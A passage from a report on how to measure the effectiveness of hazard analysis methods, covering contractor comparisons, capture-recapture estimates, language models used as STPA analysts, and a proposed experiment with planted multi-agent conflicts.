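| Midpoint | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

The midpoint figures leave out optional features that the customer later abandoned. By the end, the estimate suggests that the two contractors together had missed only about one hazard. Caseley and colleagues plausibly suggest that the contractors' work had matured, but the auditors used judgement to match the entries, so part of the improvement may be due to the change of auditor. The contractors also followed the same standard and used similar techniques, so they could have missed the same hazards.

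Matching the two contractors' hazards was easy for entries such as "inadvertent operation" of a named function. It was harder when one contractor wrote "human error" and the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals. Some unmatched hazards looked obvious in hindsight, such as excessive vibration, which only one contractor listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the other did.

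Caseley and colleagues compare their measure with three that Suokas had proposed:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for the two contractors at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Detection efficiency | A team's hazards ÷ the estimated total | 85% and 88% |
| Reliability | A team's hazards ÷ all the hazards that anyone found | 87% and 89% |
| Coverage | A method's hazards ÷ all the hazards found of the kind the method looks for | Not applicable, as it compares methods |
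| Validity | Hazards in accident reports that the method had found ÷ all hazards in accident reports | No accident data |

Coverage can be misleading as a measure of how well a method finds unsafe interactions. An FMEA that covers only single failures could score 100% while missing every conflict point, because conflict points are not among the hazards it is meant to find. Validity is closer to what a company wants to know, since it is measured against hazards from real events. However, the accident data may not exist until the system is old, and even then some hazards may never have caused an accident. In Suokas's experiments, HAZOP scored 89% for coverage and 71% for validity.

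Each contractor in the defence project spent about 350 hours preparing an initial list of hazards, setting safety criteria and writing the first safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe. Their totals differed by less than 2%, so the time spent is unlikely to explain why one found a hazard that the other missed. The hours include work other than finding hazards, so they cannot be used to calculate how long each additional hazard took to find.

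The contractors did not always agree on how severe a hazard was, even when both had found it. They gave the same severity to 23 of their 35 common hazards. Their ratings differed by two or more levels for five hazards, including two that were rated negligible by one contractor and catastrophic by the other. Some differences were justified, such as when one design used more toxic materials. A company that acts only on the hazards rated most severe could still ignore a conflict that its analysts had found.

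### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models can list hazards quickly and cheaply. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a position paper (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, February 2025), proposes that software developers use them to carry out a modified STPA under human supervision. Developers often lack training in safety engineering, and a full analysis can take too long for a product that changes every few weeks.

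Hong and his co-authors illustrate the proposal with an application that recommends walking trails. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. They then merged similar hazards with the model's help, leaving 50, and a person decided how detailed the entries should be. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of the hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

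These figures don't show how many of the 50 hazards were real or how many others the model missed. Some entries would not count as hazards under Leveson and Thomas's definition. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing remedy. The price also leaves out the time needed to check the results, which would take a person about 19 hours for 1,159 hazards at one minute each. Hong and colleagues use the example to illustrate what developers could do, and they did not compare the list with one from experienced analysts.

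*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published in July 2026, reports more measurements. Its tool guides a language model through STPA. To ensure the model covers all four types of unsafe control action, the software creates a slot for each type under every command in the control structure. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply.

Each slot covers a single command, so the slots do not solve the problem of several controllers. In the replica example, no slot would cover both removals together. The tool's written principles include an instruction for the model to consider interaction hazards, but the paper's main results do not measure how many it finds.

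The paper measures other properties of the tool. Its researchers had written 29 principles for AI tools that assist with hazard analysis, 21 on the content of an analysis and eight on matters such as keeping records. When the tool analysed its own design, two of Anthropic's models together recovered 18 of the 21 and all eight of the others. A weaker pair of models recovered 12 and three, so the choice of model affects the result. The score may not carry over to an unfamiliar group of agents, because the researchers wrote the correct answers and tested the tool on itself. The eight principles on record-keeping and similar matters did reappear when they tried a second tool, written by other people.

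On 20 adversarial test prompts, adding the 21 principles raised the mean safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 (*p* < 0.001). General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it. The score measures how safely the tool behaves as an assistant, not how well it finds hazards.

Runs with models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, a range that may reflect differences between the systems as well as between the models. An early method of matching the models' lists showed total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. A later version, which compared the words in each entry, gave a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a method that compared meanings. The choice of matching method could therefore change a capture-recapture estimate more than a real difference between the models would.

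Capture-recapture is also risky when both lists come from language models. Two runs of the same model may omit the same conflicts because they share the same training, and the large overlap between their lists would then make them look nearly complete. Models from different vendors might reduce this problem, but they could still share much of their training data.

None of the paper's four main findings compares the hazards the tool found with those found by expert analysts. Such a comparison would have to give the tool and the experts the same documents and record the experts' time, including time spent correcting the model. It should also report valid hazards that only the model found, because a model that is worse than an expert at finding conflicts could still be worth two dollars if it occasionally found one the expert had missed.

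### An experiment with planted conflicts

To measure how well a method finds conflict points, researchers need systems whose conflicts they already know. They could build small groups of agents that share databases, budgets or code, and plant several kinds of conflict: stale readings, deadlocks, exhausted supplies, failed handovers and effects that pass through a third program. They would then confirm that each conflict is real by making it happen, for example by pausing the cost agent after it reads the count. Some systems should have no planted conflicts, so that researchers can also measure false alarms.

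The analysts should be people who did not build the systems and do not know how many conflicts to expect. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that future comparisons use teams of three or four and a benchmark list of hazards from experienced analysts. Rotating the methods among the teams, as in Stuttgart, would help separate the effect of a method from the skill of the people using it.

Another team would look for the same conflicts by running the agents together. It would have the same budget as the teams doing hazard analysis, covering both staff time and calls to the language models. Without this team, the experiment could show that one method of analysis was better than another, but not that a company should pay for either. A testing team that ran 100 copies of the replica system at once might find the double removal within an hour or two, without any hazard analysis. A further team could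 spend half its budget on hazard analysis and half on tests that try to trigger the conflicts it predicted.

Before seeing the results, the researchers would have to decide what counts as finding a conflict. A correct answer could name the controllers, what they share, and the context in which their actions become hazardous, because "the agents may interfere with each other" is too vague to help a designer. Judges would match the answers to the planted conflicts without knowing which method each team had used. If a team reported a conflict that nobody had planted, the researchers could try to trigger it and add it to the list if it occurred. They could then report the cost per confirmed conflict and the time spent on false alarms.

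The experiment would need to be much larger than those so far. The Stuttgart experiment, for example, had three group results per method. Suppose that analysts find 60% of the planted conflicts with one method and 40% with another. Researchers would need about 95 results per method to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here, one result is one team's success or failure on one conflict. They would need more if results within a team were correlated, as they probably would be.

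ParallACT, the benchmark of paired coding requests, already provides part of the material. It excluded competing requests whose separate solutions could be merged, and these could serve as the harmless cases. Analysts could read each pair of requests and predict whether two agents working separately would produce code that fails, and why. They could then run the agents to check their predictions.

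Planted conflicts will tend to resemble those that researchers already understand, so it would be useful to test analysts on real accidents too, giving them only documents that existed before the accident. The STPA handbook mentions this design, and it would be persuasive if the organisers registered every case in advance and published the failures as well as the successes. For a language model, the accident would also have to be more recent than its training data, because a model trained on the investigation report can give the right answer without doing the analysis.
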